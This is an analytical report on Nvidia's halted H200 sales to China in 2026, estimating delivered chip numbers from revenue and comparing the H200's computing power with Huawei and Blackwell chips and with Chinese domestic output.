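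Nvidia also left the chips out of its sales forecast for the next quarter, but that means little by itself. In August Nvidia (2026) had likewise assumed no revenue from selling data-centre computing chips to China, and it then sold $2.4 billion of them there. The statement that shipments had stopped was new in November.

Several things could have contributed to Nvidia's decision to stop selling H200s to China. Beijing was still refusing large imports. Kress had told investors in August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), that the Hopper shipments were lowering the company's profit margin. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, describes Nvidia's new management as clearly more cautious about China. The new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's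 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia has not named any of these as the reason.

The halt cost Nvidia little. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion the company earned from data centres that quarter, and customers elsewhere wanted more than it could supply.

The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access the day before Kress spoke. The rule also requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, and requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). This rule is separate from the January rule on the H200.

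### How many chips did Nvidia deliver?

Kress gave the revenue but not the number of chips, so the number has to be estimated by dividing the revenue by a price per chip. The only recorded sale with such a price is a Chinese university's purchase of two H200s in October 2026 for 437,350 yuan each (EconoTimes, *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment*, 2026). Caixin converts $2.4 billion to about 16 billion yuan, and at that rate the university paid about $65,600 per chip. But it bought them during a severe shortage, probably through a reseller, and Nvidia's own price was almost certainly much lower.

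The unofficial server price from autumn 2025 is a better guide. An eight-chip server cost about 2 million yuan, or 250,000 yuan ($37,500) per chip. That is probably still too high, because it includes the rest of the server and whatever premium sellers charged because Washington still barred the chip from China. The last row of the table therefore uses an assumed price of $25,000 per chip.

| Price used | Price per chip | Chips that $2.4 billion would buy |
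|---|---|---|
| University purchase, October 2026 | $65,600 | 37,000 |
| Unofficial server price, autumn 2025 | $37,500 | 64,000 |
| Assumed Nvidia price | $25,000 | 96,000 |

At the two lower prices, Nvidia would have sold 64,000 to 96,000 chips in the quarter to 25 October. It also sold some H200s in the previous quarter. Kress said in August that these made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, which was $89 billion, so they brought in less than $890 million. That would add at most 24,000 chips at the higher price and 36,000 at the lower. Kessler's testimony in July suggests that few chips were sold earlier. The total is therefore between about 60,000 and 130,000.

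Reuters's account fits the lower half of that range better, since six companies with 10,000 chips each would have 60,000 in total. Nvidia's revenue may also include chips that Chinese customers bought but had to leave in Hong Kong, in which case fewer reached the mainland. Smuggled chips would be extra, and nobody has published a count of them.

The revenue is too low for Nvidia to have already sold the 600,000 H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong. At $25,000 each, they would have brought in $15 billion, more than four times what Nvidia could have earned from licensed sales to China in both quarters together. The two figures are compatible if Nvidia still owned most of the stockpile. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, which suggests that it did. But Reuters did not identify the owner, and if Kessler was right that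 very few H200s had reached even Hong Kong by mid-July, nearly all of the 600,000 must have arrived in less than four months.

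## How much computing power could the sales add to China, and how much did they add?

A million H200s, roughly the most that the January rule's cap might allow, would have added at least as much computing power as China got from its own AI chips in 2026. Nvidia probably delivered 60,000 to 130,000, which added something like 7% to 33% as much as the Chinese chips. The range is wide because estimates of deliveries and of Chinese chip production each vary by a factor of about two.

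### The H200 and Huawei's chips

IFP says the H200 has almost six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip the US government had been willing to license. But its appendix lists 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H200 and 296 trillion for the H20, a ratio of 6.7.

The gap with Huawei is much smaller. Compared with the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, the H200 has about 32% more processing power, which matters most for training, and 50% more memory bandwidth, which usually limits inference. IFP puts these advantages at 16% and 32% per dollar. But Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest because their software is less reliable, especially in large clusters. The Council on Foreign Relations cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. The H100 has the same processing power as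 the H200 but slower memory, so if that finding is right, the H200 performs at least 67% better than the 910C.

Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950, is slower than the 910C. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half the speed of an H200. Huawei probably made the processor smaller so that fewer would come out defective. The first version, the 950PR, has only a third of the H200's memory bandwidth because Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory and used a cheaper kind. A second version, due in the last quarter of 2026, has nearly as much bandwidth as the H200 but uses the same processor as the 950PR.

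Unlike the H200, the 950 can calculate with 4-bit numbers (FP4), and it does so twice as fast as with 8-bit numbers (FP8). For work that tolerates the lower precision, its rated speed is about the same as that of an H200 working in FP8. IFP's comparison is out of date on this point because it assumed that Huawei's chips could not calculate in FP4.

### The H200 and Blackwell

Nvidia has advertised its Blackwell chips as 30 times better than the H200 at inference, but it compared single chips on a task that suits Blackwell unusually well. IFP compared what a buyer gets for the same money and found the two nearly equal for many inference tasks.

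Nvidia's task was to get fast answers from a large "mixture-of-experts" model, which is divided into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word. The parts sit on different chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia's GB200 system links 72 Blackwell chips at high speed, whereas an H200 server links eight. Nvidia also ran Blackwell in FP4 and the H200 in FP8. IFP takes out these advantages one at a time:

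| Blackwell's advantage | H200s in a larger network | Ordinary H200 servers, slow answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's claim | 30 | 30 |
| With both chips in FP8 (÷ 2) | 15 | 15 |
| Without the network advantage (÷ 3.5 or ÷ 6) | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Allowing for the H200's lower price (÷ 2.5) | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Neither column describes an ordinary chatbot. The first assumes a network that Nvidia marketed in 2023 for up to 256 Hopper chips but no longer appears to sell. IFP thinks Chinese engineers might be able to recreate it. The second is based on a test at four tokens (fragments of words) a second, while commercial services often run at 70 to 200. Industry experts told IFP that Blackwell would be 2.5 to 5 times better per dollar than ordinary H200 servers for running a large model at normal speed. That is probably the most useful figure for a company like ByteDance.

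Nvidia's later data are closer to IFP's. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* reports that in December 2025 Nvidia published a tenfold gain over H200 servers on some models. If that is also a chip-for-chip comparison, the gain is about fourfold after adjusting for price.

For training, IFP estimates that H200s give about 70% as much performance per dollar as the B300, the top Blackwell chip, when both work in FP8. Its inputs show where this comes from. Matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers. Going by rental prices, those servers cost 1.23 times as much as the B300 server, while their networking costs 2.25 times as much and their electricity 1.52 times. In a typical training cluster, servers make up 71% of the cost, networking 19% and energy 10%, so the relative cost is

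0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 ≈ 1.45.

IFP rounds the extra cost to 50%. A Chinese company could therefore build a training cluster as powerful as an American one if it had enough H200s and could pay about 50% more, perhaps with state help.

FP4 would make this much harder. A B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, while an H200 does arithmetic no faster in FP4, so IFP estimates that the H200 delivers only 20% of the B300's training performance per dollar when FP4 is usable. FP4 makes less difference to inference because an H200 can store a model in FP4 and convert the numbers to FP8 to calculate, which halves the data it has to move from memory.

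In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading company training models at Blackwell's full FP4 speed. Nvidia's research had shown promising results, but only on a small model with 12 billion parameters. OpenAI had used FP4 for part of the work on its GPT-OSS model and higher precision for the rest, which gives up the extra speed. IFP expected some companies to go further in 2026. There is little public evidence on whether they did, so the FP8 and FP4 figures are best read as the two ends of a range.

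### Forecasts of the American lead

IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026 if companies used FP8, and 49 times as much if they could use FP4. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that lead to 1.3–4.0 times with FP8, or 2.1–6.7 times with FP4, depending mostly on how many chips Chinese companies bought.

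IFP's text describes both ranges as FP4, but the lower one must be for FP8, because FP4 speeds up Blackwell chips and American companies have far more of them. The summary also gives the lowest figure as 1.2 instead of 1.3, without explaining the difference.

The low figures assume that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as IFP had expected them to spend on Blackwell chips, with up to $15 billion in state subsidies and no limit on quantity. The Council on Foreign Relations considered a similarly large sale of three million H200s in 2026. It said the sale would give China more computing power than the country could produce itself in a single year until at least 2028. Both forecasts came before the January rule, which capped sales well below that scale.

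CNAS estimated that China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s under the cap, counting both the H200 and AMD's MI325X. For China's own output in 2026, it averaged a SemiAnalysis forecast of 300,000 Huawei 910Cs and a Bloomberg forecast of 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of a planned successor. That average was equivalent to about 390,000 H200s, so the permitted imports would have been more than twice Chinese production.

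McGuire calculated that one million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250% over what domestic chips alone would provide. That implies domestic output equivalent to 400,000 H200s, almost the same as CNAS's estimate. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) gave a lower estimate of Chinese production, with the permitted exports at about four times what China could make.

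All three now appear to underestimate Chinese production. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with as much processing power as 880,000 H100s (or 880,000 H200s). Huawei itself expects to make the same number of chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis had assumed that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit production, but Huawei avoided the shortage by using other memory in its 950PR chip, which makes up half of Epoch AI's total. Roughly another third of the total is chips that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

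By Epoch AI's figures, a million H200s would have added about 114% to Huawei's output, less than half of McGuire's estimate. The increase in memory bandwidth would have been similar, about 125%, because Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the combined bandwidth of about 800,000 H200s.

Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to how many chips China made, but it may still understate the H200s' share of computing power because it counts Huawei's chips at their rated speed, which their software would reduce in practice. However, it also leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, whose production would make that share smaller.

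### What the deliveries added

Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, gives 750,000 as the upper limit on licensed sales. If a million H200s add 250%, 750,000 add about 190%, so China would install nearly three times as much computing power as it would have from domestic chips alone. This fits a later remark by McGuire, whom Machine Herald quotes as telling The National that the sales would "triple" the computing power China adds in a year.

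That limit assumes ten buyers with 75,000 chips each. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* says that only the Financial Times has reported a higher limit, of 100,000 chips per company.

The same calculation works for smaller numbers. The table compares several quantities with McGuire's implied figure for Chinese output and with Epoch AI's:

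| H200s | Added to domestic output of 400,000 (McGuire) | Added to domestic output of 880,000 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (McGuire's estimate of the cap) | 250% | 114% |
| 750,000 (licensed by Washington) | 188% | 85% |
| 600,000 (waiting in Hong Kong in November) | 150% | 68% |
| 200,000 (upper limit reported from Beijing in July) | 50% | 23% |
| 130,000 (high estimate of deliveries) | 33% | 15% |
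| 60,000 (low estimate of deliveries) | 15% | 7% |

The delivery estimates depend on the price Nvidia charged. The Institute for Progress reports that Chinese companies placed orders at around $27,000 per chip. At that price, Nvidia would have delivered 89,000 to 122,000 H200s, which would have increased China's computing power by 10% to 14%, based on Epoch AI's figures.

The research firm Trivium China (2026) thought that even with the 200,000 H200s Beijing was reportedly ready to let in, Chinese developers could keep training models but would still have "a real compute shortfall" against their American rivals. The actual deliveries barely changed the balance. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's output. Adding the delivered H200s to Huawei's total reduces that ratio to between 23 and 25.

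The chips were also divided among companies, none of which is known to have received more than about 10,000. That is enough for useful training runs, but not for a cluster of the size that McGuire feared. At the end of 2025, the world's largest AI data centre, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. All the H200s delivered to China would have provided less than half of that computing power.

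Some of the chips may not be on the mainland, but Chinese companies could still use them. The Next Web points out that engineers on the mainland can reach computers in Hong Kong over a network. However, chips in a warehouse add no computing power until someone installs and powers them.

The percentages compare the H200s only with chips that China made in 2026, and China's existing stock is much larger. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The delivered H200s would be 2% to 5% of it. A separate ChinaTalk analysis reached the same total by working back from the needs of Chinese AI models. It found a minimum need of 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumed that China uses only 20% of its capacity at any time. If the true rate were 40%, the total would be 1.4 million, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence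 than it seems. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

Chinese companies can also rent chips through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) estimated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60% to China's computing power. If that is right, renting adds much more than the H200 deliveries did, and the November rule on remote access could deprive China of more computing power than the end of Nvidia's shipments. Smuggled Blackwell chips would also add to the total, and so would the weaker Nvidia graphics cards that Chinese companies ordered in 2026, if Beijing lets them in.

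### The cost to American buyers

Making H200s for China can leave fewer chips for American customers. BIS requires exporters to certify that this will not happen, but the rule gives no method for checking. The Institute for Progress proposes a method that treats chips Nvidia already had in stock differently from chips it would have to make.

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and few customers outside China wanted to buy them. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from a peak of 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. The Institute for Progress therefore found only weak evidence that selling this stock to China would deprive Americans of chips.

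It did find reasons for doubt. The price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025, which suggests American companies still had a use for the chips. The Chinese price of $27,000 was also below the $30,000 to $34,000 that American online sellers were asking. An American company that would have paid $27,000 but was never offered that price has lost out. But some large customers reportedly pay only $17,000 to $19,000, so BIS would need Nvidia's private price data to settle the question.

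New production is another matter, because H200s compete with newer chips for scarce manufacturing capacity, memory and packaging. The trade-off is easiest to see in the memory. An H200 and a B200 use the same type of memory stack, six in the H200 and eight in the B200. The memory for 100,000 H200s would therefore be enough for 75,000 B200s, each of which does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The computing power lost for each unit that China gains is

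(75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) ≈ 1.7.

The Institute for Progress presents this as a maximum because it assumes that memory suppliers cannot increase production at all. Who bears the loss depends on how Nvidia gets the capacity. If it uses capacity it has already reserved, its own Blackwell and Rubin customers wait longer. If it books more, the loss could fall on Google, Amazon, AMD or even Apple, which also depends on TSMC.

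Nvidia's decisions suggest the trade-off is real. The company made about 250,000 new H200s in early 2026, then stopped in early March while it waited for Beijing's approval, and reportedly used the capacity for Rubin chips to meet American demand. Later that month, Huang said production for China was restarting.

By the memory calculation, those 250,000 chips could have left American customers with up to 187,500 fewer B200s. Those B200s would provide under 2% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, so the effect on the American lead was small, though an individual customer could face a long delay.

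Nvidia may not have needed to make new H200s for its Chinese customers. It had delivered at most about 130,000 to them by late October, far fewer than the 700,000 it reportedly held before the new production began. Unless Nvidia had sold most of that stock elsewhere, the stock could have covered all of those deliveries. Any newly made H200s among the 600,000 in Hong Kong had used scarce manufacturing capacity but had not yet added to anyone's computing power.
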